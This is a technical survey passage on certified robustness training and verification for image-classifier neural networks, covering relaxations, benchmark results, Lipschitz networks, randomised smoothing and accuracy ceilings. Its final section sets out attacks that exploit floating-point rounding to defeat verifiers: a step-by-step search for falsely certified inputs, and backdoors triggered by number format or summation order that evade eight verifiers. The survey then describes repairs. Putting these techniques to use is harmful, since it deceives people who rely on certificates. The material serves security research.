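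The best evidence that jumps matter comes from an experiment that deliberately loosened interval bounds. One version widened every interval before each ReLU by a fixed amount ω at both ends. Other versions widened it by a varying amount between 0 and ω that jumped as the bounds changed, which made them tighter than the first but discontinuous. With ω = 2 on MNIST, the continuous version gave 73.4% certified accuracy. The version with the fewest jumps gave 78.3%, one with 100 times as many gave 68.0%, and one with 1,000 times as many gave 11.3%, the score of a network that always gives the same answer. A few jumps lowered accuracy less than the extra tightness raised it, but many jumps made training fail.

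Removing the jumps from existing relaxations did not solve the problem. Fixing CROWN's lower slope at 1, for example, stops the switching but creates a new jump when a unit turns fully off. Extending the same line to units that are always off removes that jump but makes the bounds much looser. Both versions produced worse networks than CROWN, and none of the modifications Jovanović and colleagues tried did better than intervals. The ranking held when they repeated some experiments with other starting weights, learning rates and optimisers. Continuity and sensitivity are therefore a plausible explanation, though the experiments cannot determine how much each contributes.

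### How interval training changes the network

The tightness scores in the first table come from a network that was not trained on bounds. After training on intervals, the same relaxation can be nearly exact. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured this with propagation tightness, the width of the smallest box around the network's true outputs divided by the width of the box that interval arithmetic gives. A value of 1 means the intervals are exact. Applying the earlier layer, which turned (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), twice gave a true radius of 2 and an interval radius of 4, so the propagation tightness is 0.5.

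In a two-layer linear network, each input affects each output along one path through each hidden unit. Mao and colleagues proved that interval bounds are exact for every input box only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them change the output in the same direction. If one path adds x and another subtracts it, the true effect is zero, but interval arithmetic adds the widths of both ranges.

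This condition limits what the network can compute. Suppose no weight is zero, x₁ and x₂ both raise the first output, and x₁ also raises the second. Then x₂ must also raise the second output, so the network cannot compute both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. With ten inputs and ten outputs, the designer can choose only 19 of the 100 signs freely. A network can avoid this limit by setting some weights to zero, for instance by passing x₁ and x₂ through separate hidden units, but it then needs enough units to keep the inputs separate.

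Random starting weights are far from meeting the condition. In a two-layer linear network with 500 hidden units, the expected true width is about 5.6% of the expected interval width, and this share shrinks exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues proved that reducing the extra loss caused by the perturbation ball does not lower propagation tightness, but only for linear networks and under strong assumptions. These include that the ratio of true to interval width is the same for every input and output, and that when the weights change, the true widths change proportionally much less than the interval widths.

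Their measurements on ReLU networks are more informative. For these networks, they compute the ratio over a box around each picture so small that no unit switches on or off within it. The table gives results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. COLT trains without interval bounds, and IBP-R uses them only as a weak penalty. The accuracies for both methods come from earlier papers.

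| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Propagation tightness, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Propagation tightness, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 0.001 | not reported | 69.3% | 0.007 | not reported |
| COLT | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
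| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

At both radii, clean accuracy falls as propagation tightness rises. At 8/255, the two methods with nearly exact intervals certify the most images. At 2/255, however, tighter propagation does not bring higher certified accuracy. Although IBP-R's intervals are about 30 times too wide, it certifies almost 11 points more than IBP because the final verifier does not rely on intervals alone.

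The measurements also help explain why certified training favours wide networks of moderate depth. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers using interval bounds for perturbations of 2/255, and certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers. Widening a CNN7 kept raising that accuracy, but by smaller and smaller amounts. On test images, doubling the width raised certified accuracy from 60.87% to 62.03% with IBP-R and from 62.84% to 63.28% with SABR.

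### Smoothing the loss

If tight relaxations are hard to train on because the loss has jumps and local optima, smoothing it should help. Balauca and colleagues replace the loss at the current weights with its average when Gaussian noise is added to those weights. They proved that this average is continuous and infinitely differentiable, provided the original loss does not grow too fast as the weights grow.

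In the one-weight example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns the jump into a slope. The averaged lower bound is 0.98 at w = −0.2, 0.54 at w = 0 and 0.22 at w = 0.2, so the gradient now reflects the drop before w reaches zero. Too little noise leaves the jumps almost as steep as before, and too much flattens the loss until it no longer indicates where the good weights are.

Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. PGPE adds random noise to the weights, subtracts the same noise, and compares the two losses. After doing this for 128 pairs, it moves the weights in the directions that lowered the loss. They started PGPE from a network trained with PGD and obtained these certified accuracies:

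| Relaxation and training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, ordinary gradients | 91.23% | 77.23% | 37.69% | 25.72% |
| CROWN, ordinary gradients | 90.04% | 66.69% | 36.72% | 22.97% |
| Intervals, PGPE | 87.02% | 74.00% | 34.09% | 21.75% |
| CROWN, PGPE | 91.53% | 74.28% | 38.95% | 22.19% |

When both are trained with PGPE, CROWN beats intervals in every column. This may be partly because training starts from PGD-trained networks, on which intervals are extremely loose. CROWN with PGPE beats intervals with ordinary gradients, a stronger baseline, only at the two small radii.

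PGPE never differentiates the bounds, so it also works with α-CROWN, which optimises its slopes. On a network with 1,100 parameters, switching from CROWN to α-CROWN raised certified accuracy slightly, from 85.00% to 85.15%. But PGPE is far too slow for large networks. One run on a network with about 5,000 parameters took 304 hours of GPU time.

The other method, RGS, averages the ordinary gradients at two noisy copies of the weights, which only doubles the computation needed for training. This average estimates the slope of the smoothed loss poorly when the loss has jumps. At w = 0 in the example, about half the noisy weights are negative, where the slope of the bound is 0, and half are positive, where it is 1. The average slope is therefore 0.5, but the smoothed bound has a slope of about −3.5. Because RGS does not account for the jump, any benefit must come from something else, such as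 avoiding narrow local optima.

RGS nevertheless worked well at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training a five-layer network on CROWN bounds with RGS gave 54.91% certified accuracy, compared with 53.16% without RGS and 53.81% for MTL-IBP. A wider version reached 59.34%, compared with 56.36% for MTL-IBP, and also had higher clean accuracy. At 8/255, RGS reached only 25.25%, behind plain interval training at 29.12%. Starting from the interval-trained network raised the RGS result to 29.25%, below MTL-IBP's 29.62%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii require the strong restrictions that intervals impose on the weights.

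They could not test a CNN7 because training it with CROWN bounds takes too much computation. Their best result at 2/255 is about five points below the 64.41% that MTL-IBP reached with a CNN7 in *CTBENCH*. Tight relaxations can therefore train better networks of the same size at small radii, but interval bounds still give better results in practice because they can be used to train much larger networks.

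### The convex barrier

Experiments with today's optimisers do not show what a relaxation could achieve with perfect training. Some theorems address part of this question, namely how good the bounds can be on a network that is already trained.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, studied relaxations that replace each activation function separately with a convex set. For ReLUs, the tightest such set is the triangle. They proved that the dual methods of the time, including Wong and Kolter's, cannot give a tighter bound than the linear program built from the tightest sets. The proof assumes that the set of inputs is convex and that the activation functions act on separate units or non-overlapping groups of units.

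To see how good that limit is, they solved the linear programs exactly for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The results were only slightly better than Wong and Kolter's bounds, which take much less computation. The smallest perturbation with which PGD could change the answer was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radius that could be proved safe using the relaxation.

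*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a relaxation that overcomes this limit while still treating one unit at a time. It links a unit's output to each of its inputs, whereas the triangle relaxation uses only their weighted sum. Other relaxations treat several units together, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even the best convex relaxation of whole layers, applied one layer at a time, can give a bound arbitrarily far from the true one.

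In one example, two inputs between −1 and 1 pass through a linear layer and two ReLUs, whose outputs (u₁, u₂) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but not (1, 1). The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which has a true minimum of 1. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the function is 0, so the relaxation cannot prove a lower bound above 0. Multiplying the output weights by 100 makes this error 100 times as large.

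Even a relaxation that covers several layers jointly can give arbitrarily loose bounds. If it covers any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, this happens for some ReLU network, whatever convex polytope the inputs fill. A complete verifier therefore needs an additional method, such as branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts and bounds each one. Under the stopping rules that Mao and colleagues define, branch and bound never needs more parts with the best layer-by-layer relaxation than with a single-neuron one, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. But each part takes longer to bound, so this does not show that the layer-by-layer relaxation saves time in general.

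### Does a certifiable network exist, and can training find it?

Certified training only has to find one accurate network on which the bounds work. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that such a network exists even for interval bounds. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain and any error δ > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function to within δ, and its interval bounds on every box of inputs are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on that box.

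Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a result that is compatible with this theorem, though it seems to contradict it. For three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with alternating labels, the balls around the points touch at radius 1. No single ReLU network, whatever its shape, lets intervals prove the right labels for every radius below 1. The two theorems are compatible because of the gap δ. At a fixed radius such as 0.99, there is a little room between the balls, and Baader and colleagues' theorem provides a suitable network. One network can't work for every radius below 1 because that room shrinks to nothing as the balls approach contact, and the score has to change sign there with no room for error.

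For networks with one hidden layer, the limit applies even when the balls are well apart. Mirman and colleagues proved this for points that lie 2 apart with alternating labels. Intervals cannot certify any such network at radius r on ⌈2/r⌉ + 5 or more of these points. At r = 0.5, certification therefore fails on nine points, even though some network with one hidden layer is robust on all nine. Deeper networks can avoid this limit.

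Mirman and colleagues suggest that their results explain why certified accuracy is so far below ordinary accuracy, but this seems unlikely for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Yang and colleagues found that the balls around training pictures of different classes are far from touching. Baader and colleagues' theorem therefore implies that some ReLU network has 100% certified accuracy on the training set using only interval bounds. The theorem does not give that network's size or its accuracy on new pictures.

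Exact bounds are a stricter requirement than bounds within δ. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every monotonic piecewise linear function of one variable has a ReLU network for which interval bounds are exact. With two inputs, no single-neuron relaxation gives exact bounds even for max(x₁, x₂), whatever ReLU network computes it. One such network computes x₂ + h, where h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives h ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ½, so the upper bound on the output is 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. A relaxation that also relates h to x₂ can use h ≤ 1 − x₂, which gives exactly 1.

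Mao, Zhang and Vechev proved that the best layer-by-layer relaxation has no such restriction. For every continuous piecewise linear function on a convex polytope, some ReLU network computes the function and has exact bounds under this relaxation. But their construction adds layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum, so building the network requires already knowing the values that the verifier is supposed to find.

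All these results concern whether a suitable network exists. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) extends the existence result for intervals to other activation functions, but also shows that no efficient method can construct such networks in general, with any relaxation. This is a worst-case result, so training may still succeed on ordinary pictures. Mao, Zhang and Vechev suggest that training on multi-neuron relaxations could work better than on single-neuron ones, but they have not tried it. Greater expressive power does not guarantee better results, since hBox also allows better networks than intervals do, but training on it found worse ones.

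## How much accuracy can be certified today?

With certified training, robustness can now be proved for about 65% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 2/255, but for only about 36% to 40% at 8/255. The table gives results that Melis and colleagues compiled in June 2026. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. All methods except SortNet train a CNN7.

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
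|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | 99.08 / 98.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-DIST | not reported | not reported | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 99.25 / 98.53 | 98.85 / 93.98 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
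| SortNet | 99.01 / 98.14 | 98.46 / 93.40 | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

The newer methods help most at small radii on the harder datasets. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 9 percentage points higher than IBP's, and its accuracy on clean images is almost 12 points higher. At 8/255, the five methods that train a CNN7 are within 0.6 points of each other in certified accuracy.

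Progress since 2018 has been just as uneven. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 15 points higher at 2/255 than what a mixed-integer solver certified for Gowal and colleagues' interval-trained networks, but less than 4 points higher at 8/255. One of the CNN7s from the 2026 verification competition has a higher certified accuracy than AD-CERT at 2/255, at 66.04%.

Accuracy is much lower on datasets with more classes. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma reports that CC-DIST averages 28.62% clean accuracy and 14.12% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 1/255.

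### Where the gap to adversarial training comes from

At 8/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is about 39 points below the highest reported accuracies under attack, which are around 75%. Melis and colleagues also tested the adversarially trained teachers, which have the same architecture as the AD-CERT students, so part of this gap can be broken down:

| Test set and radius | Teacher under AutoAttack | AD-CERT under AutoAttack | AD-CERT certified |
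|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, switching from adversarial to certified training lowers accuracy under attack by 5.30 points. The verifier's limits account for a further loss of at most 0.85 points, the share of images that are neither successfully attacked nor proved robust. At 2/255, the drop from training is 4.02 points and the unproved share is 3.31%. A larger unproved share is expected at small radii, where training leaves more for branch and bound to prove.

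The remaining 33 points are the gap between the teacher and other adversarially trained networks, so certification does not directly cause them. The leading networks are much larger than a CNN7, and some were trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time between the two groups. If certified training cannot benefit as much from larger networks and more data, certification indirectly causes part of the gap.

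The 5.30 points also depend on how good the teacher is. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues trained a CNN7 with PGD at 8/255 that had only 35.93% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly less than the 36.11% their SABR network had under a comparable attack. EDAC, a newer adversarial training method, reached 42.48%. On MNIST at 0.3, the certified network is more robust than its teacher. Its proven accuracy is 93.98%, while the teacher's accuracy under attack is 93.83%, which is an upper bound on the teacher's true robust accuracy.

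Clean accuracy falls far more. A CNN7 with ordinary training classifies 91.27% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The teacher adversarially trained at 8/255 classifies 73.55% correctly, and the AD-CERT student 53.69%.

### How firm are these figures?

Small differences in the first table mean little, because results vary from one training run to the next. De Palma trained each network six times. At 8/255, CC-DIST averaged 35.05% certified accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.50 points, so single runs typically differ from their average by about half a point. That is almost as large as the whole spread between the CNN7 methods at that radius. CC-IBP, the same method without a teacher, averaged 34.89%, so the teacher made no detectable difference to certified accuracy. At 2/255, the teacher raised the average from 63.51% to 64.43%, with intervals of about ±0.25 points.

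Changing the training setup can matter more than changing the method. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-DIST in their own setup at 2/255, its certified accuracy was 59.80%, compared with 64.60% in the table and 65.20% for AD-CERT in the same test. They used AD-CERT's settings for both methods and acknowledge that more tuning might help CC-DIST. The most important shared settings matched De Palma's, and Melis and colleagues name the teacher as the main remaining difference.

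Older methods have had the same problem. Mao and colleagues found that papers often copied the results of earlier methods instead of rerunning them, even when the verifier or its time limit had changed. They also found that some programs computed the averages used in batch normalisation from only part of a batch, and some used different averages for the attack and for the loss. They corrected these errors, tuned every method systematically and used one verifier throughout.

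Much of the claimed progress at large radii then disappeared. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy shrank from 0.52 to 0.10 points on MNIST at radius 0.3, and from 0.47 to 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Most of the lead remained at small radii, where it fell from 10.39 to 8.42 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 8.22 to 7.91 points on TinyImageNet.

Even with careful tuning, a single pair of clean and certified accuracies is a poor basis for ranking methods, because each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos therefore compared whole trade-off curves in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. For each method and benchmark, they used an automatic search to train 300 networks with different settings, and kept those that no other network beat on both accuracies. They estimated certified accuracy with quick relaxations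 during the search and used α,β-CROWN for the final figures.

The next table compares the *CTBENCH* results with networks from these curves. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: *CTBENCH* | Retuned | CIFAR-10, 8/255: *CTBENCH* | Retuned | TinyImageNet, 1/255: *CTBENCH* | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
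| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

The 2020 method CROWN-IBP gained almost 9 points of clean accuracy and 4 points of certified accuracy at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP and CROWN-IBP do best when training shifts gradually from clean to certified loss, a practice that later work had dropped as unnecessary.

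On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP certifies 30.67% of images, compared with 28.19% for AD-CERT, at almost the same clean accuracy. A retuned SABR network beats AD-CERT on both measures, with 40.61% clean and 28.86% certified accuracy. AD-CERT might also improve with the same tuning, so it is unclear which method is best on this dataset.

At 8/255, tuning mostly improved clean accuracy. All four methods contributed to the best combined curve, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. Progress also seems to have stalled on MNIST at 0.3, where tuned plain IBP reached 94.00%, about the same as AD-CERT's 93.98%.

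The retuned figures are also somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images. To measure the effect, they repeated the search on CIFAR-10, choosing settings with a validation set made up of a fifth of the training images. At 2/255, every resulting curve was worse on the test images than the one tuned on them directly, and at 8/255 nearly all were. Holding back a validation set can also leave fewer images to train on, which may explain part of the difference.

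Long time limits for verification add little to such comparisons. Cutting the limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the CIFAR-10 curves unchanged and reduced the verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours.

### Networks that limit their own sensitivity

SortNet's design limits how fast its outputs can change, so certifying it requires neither a relaxation nor branch and bound. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance ε never moves its output by more than L·ε. If every logit is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, a perturbation of size ε can lower the true class's logit by at most ε and raise another class's by at most ε, so the margin between them falls by at most 2ε. At ε = 8/255, a single pass through the network therefore certifies any image with a clean margin above 16/255, or about 0.063.

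SortNet's units are based on ℓ∞ distances. A simple unit might store the point (0.2, 0.7) and output its ℓ∞ distance from the input. For the input (0.5, 0.5), the differences are 0.3 and 0.2, so the output is 0.3. If each input value can change by up to 0.1, the output stays between 0.2 and 0.4. The interval's radius is still 0.1, and it stays 0.1 through any number of such layers, whereas ordinary linear layers usually widen the intervals.

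However, such units are hard to train. Only the largest difference affects the output, so at each step the gradient reaches just one of the unit's inputs. Melis and colleagues mention this sparsity and the lack of smoothness as open problems.

At 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 4.55 points higher than AD-CERT's, and its clean accuracy is slightly higher. At 2/255 it does only about as well as IBP, and on TinyImageNet slightly worse. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at 8/255. If so, the limits must lie in which networks training can find or in how well those networks generalize to new images, because Baader and colleagues' theorem rules out such a limit on the training set.

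Most other Lipschitz networks use the ℓ2 norm. As *LiST* (2026) explains, computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so designers multiply the constants of its layers to get an upper bound. This bound can be loose. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the two together leave the input unchanged and have a constant of 1, but the product of their separate constants is 4. Many designs therefore force every layer to have a constant of 1.

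### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced another way to certify robustness in 2019. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives that answer with probability at least p, where p is above ½, the smoothed answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

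R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The formula comes from the worst case, in which the class boundary is flat. A noisy picture then stays on the right side with probability p exactly when the original is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the boundary. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32.

The guarantee is probabilistic, because p has to be estimated from a limited number of noisy copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62 for σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies that all get the same answer, the radius rises only to 0.95. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network itself.

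These radii are hard to compare with those in the tables above. An ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 8/255 times the square root of 3,072, or about 1.74, to cover the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 picture. Certifying that radius with σ = 0.25 would take about four trillion noisy copies, all classified the same way. With σ = 1, p = 0.96 would be enough, but the noise would have a standard deviation equal to the full range of pixel values. This helps explain why De Palma describes both smoothing and Lipschitz bounds as most effective in the ℓ2 norm.

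Published smoothing results may also be hard to compare with each other. Mao and colleagues point out that studies use different architectures, training procedures and noise, and they suspect that comparisons between these studies are unfair, as they found in certified training.

### Do more data and larger networks help?

Generated images have greatly improved adversarial training, but there is less evidence that they help certified training. De Palma cites a 2024 study by Altstidl and colleagues in which generated data improved 1-Lipschitz networks. Neither De Palma's ReLU networks nor AD-CERT used generated data, so their results don't show how much it would help them.

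Larger networks give mixed results. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues compared the standard CNN7 with narrower, wider, shallower and deeper networks. The wide CNN7 did very well across the trade-off curve. But with SABR, more than half of the best networks were standard CNN7s, especially where certified accuracy was highest. With MTL-IBP, a five-layer network was also on the curve. The verifier had only 300 seconds per image, which may have put the wider networks at a disadvantage.

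Lipschitz networks avoid this difficulty because their certificates need no search. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes networks with about a billion parameters and reports gains over earlier work of 8% at radius 1 and 3% at radius 36/255. Increasing either depth or width improved the results. These are ℓ2 radii, however, and on a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius only about 0.65/255. The gains show that certified training can benefit from scale, but they don't establish that it would at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

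### Is there a ceiling?

Certified networks tend to fail on the same pictures. Mao and colleagues trained six MNIST networks at radius 0.3, each with a different method, and each network left about 620 of the 10,000 test pictures uncertified. If the failures were independent, almost no picture would be left uncertified by all six networks, but 452 were. Either some pictures are intrinsically hard or the six methods, which all use interval bounds, share a weakness.

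Zhang and Sun (2024) argue in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that part of the difficulty comes from the data. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can achieve when the same input can belong to more than one class. Requiring robustness raises this minimum because the classifier must give the same answer throughout the ball. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) describes the need to agree with neighbouring points as a second source of error.

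For example, suppose inputs are single numbers, with one class spread evenly between 0 and 1 and another, equally common, between 1 and 2. A classifier that switches its prediction from the first class to the second at 1 makes essentially no mistakes. With ε = 0.1, though, it is not robust for inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, which are 10% of the total. Moving the switching point doesn't help, so no classifier can have more than 90% robust accuracy.

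Zhang and Sun calculate a ceiling of 67.49% for CIFAR-10. They compare it with 62.84%, which they give as the best certified accuracy. That figure is SABR's published result at radius 2/255, so the ceiling presumably applies to that radius. If so, the competition network's 66.04% is within 1.5 points of the ceiling.

There is good reason to doubt that the limit is so close. Zhang and Sun's ceiling applies to every classifier, verifiable or not, and it falls as the radius grows, so at 8/255 it should be no higher than 67.49%. Yet Bartoldson and colleagues' network keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at that radius. Both figures can be right only if AutoAttack fails to find perturbations that cause mistakes on more than 6% of the test images. That is possible, but years of stronger attacks have lowered the scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks by only a few points.

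The ceiling also depends on how much the classes overlap, which has to be estimated because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. The training pictures don't overlap at 2/255, since Yang and colleagues found that pictures from different classes are much further apart. If the estimated ceiling is only a few points too low, that would be enough to explain the conflict with the AutoAttack result.

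## What does a certificate leave unproved?

A certificate proves that, for one image, one radius and one set of weights, the network gives every input within that radius the same class as the image. The proof assumes exact real arithmetic, which a computer only approximates, so it may not hold for the network as it runs. It also doesn't prove that the class is correct or that an attacker will stay within the radius.

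### Rounding errors

Networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number with a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. The common 32-bit format has 24 binary digits of precision, so it cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. Computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0 instead of 1. Computing 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1, and the 64-bit format gives 1 in either order.

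In an ordinary network these errors are tiny, but a complete verifier can certify a picture whose lowest margin is just as tiny. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such pictures. They trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and certified them with MIPVerify, which solves mixed-integer programs. Their attack has three steps:

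1. Darken a certified test picture until it is only just certified, so that reducing its brightness by another ten-millionth would lose the certificate.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the ball with the lowest margin, which is now almost zero.
3. Add random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that point, keeping those that lower the margin in the running program, until it misclassifies the picture.

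The test covered 32 pictures from each of two datasets, using five ways of computing the network's convolutions. In 82 of the 320 cases, it found a misclassified input that the verifier had ruled out. A fast but less accurate convolution algorithm accounted for 32 of the 82.

CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST digits but none of the darkened versions, whose margins were too small for its bounds. Jia and Rinard could still get a false certificate from CROWN by designing the network as well. Their network had two logits, a constant 10⁻⁷ and the output of a ReLU whose input never rises above zero in exact arithmetic. Rounding errors can switch the ReLU on and change the predicted class. An attacker could do this by publishing a network for others to download and verify.

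### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that it is not enough for a verifier to allow for rounding in its own calculations. The paper calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed program could produce. The two differ because the program may use another number format or add numbers in another order. On parallel hardware, the order can vary from run to run.

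To show the difference, they added hidden backdoors to an MNIST network trained by Wong and Kolter. Each backdoor contains a unit that computes a sum like the ones above and changes the network's predictions when the result shows that the sum was computed in a particular number format or order. One network had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, run on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, had 0.11% accuracy when it classified pictures one at a time and 98.11% when it classified them in batches of ten.

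The hardest backdoor to detect adds 512 ones, then adds a very large number (2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic) and subtracts it again. Computed from left to right, the result is 512. If 2²⁴ is added before the ones, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and the result is 0. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic from left to right gets only 512, so its bounds exclude 0.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 test images. The verifiers included β-CROWN, on which α,β-CROWN builds. Every configuration detected the easiest order-based backdoor, and four detected a harder one. None detected the backdoor based on number format or the one with 512 ones. The failure to detect the 512-ones backdoor is partly theoretical, because none of the eight computing environments they tried added the numbers in an order that activated it. The format backdoor works on ordinary machines.

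### Repairs

Jia and Rinard warn against simply verifying a slightly larger ball, since the extra radius is not guaranteed to cover the rounding errors. They suggest restricting weights and signals to coarse steps. Exact results then also fall on fixed steps, so rounding to the nearest step removes any error smaller than half a step. Szász and colleagues offer no repair, but expect that a practically sound verifier will have to assume a lot about the environment, such as a fixed and known order of operations. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check network computations despite small numerical differences, notes that forcing exact reproducibility slows computation and takes engineering effort.

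Another approach is to verify the program code itself, as in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark in that paper has networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and the software verifiers solve few of its problems, according to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026).

Murray's own repair applies to certificates based on Lipschitz constants. The usual check certifies a picture if its margin is greater than L·ε, where L limits how fast the margin can change as the input moves. Murray requires instead that

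margin > L·ε + D

where D is a bound on how much rounding can change the margin anywhere in the ball. A larger L could not replace D, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. These are the certified accuracies in 32-bit arithmetic:

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with measurements |
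|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The last column uses a smaller D, which Murray obtains by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment. If the deployed network uses 64-bit arithmetic, allowing for rounding does not reduce certified accuracy. The earlier verifier GPUPoly does much worse in 32-bit arithmetic. Its certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network falls from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray's comparison undercounts GPUPoly's rounding errors.

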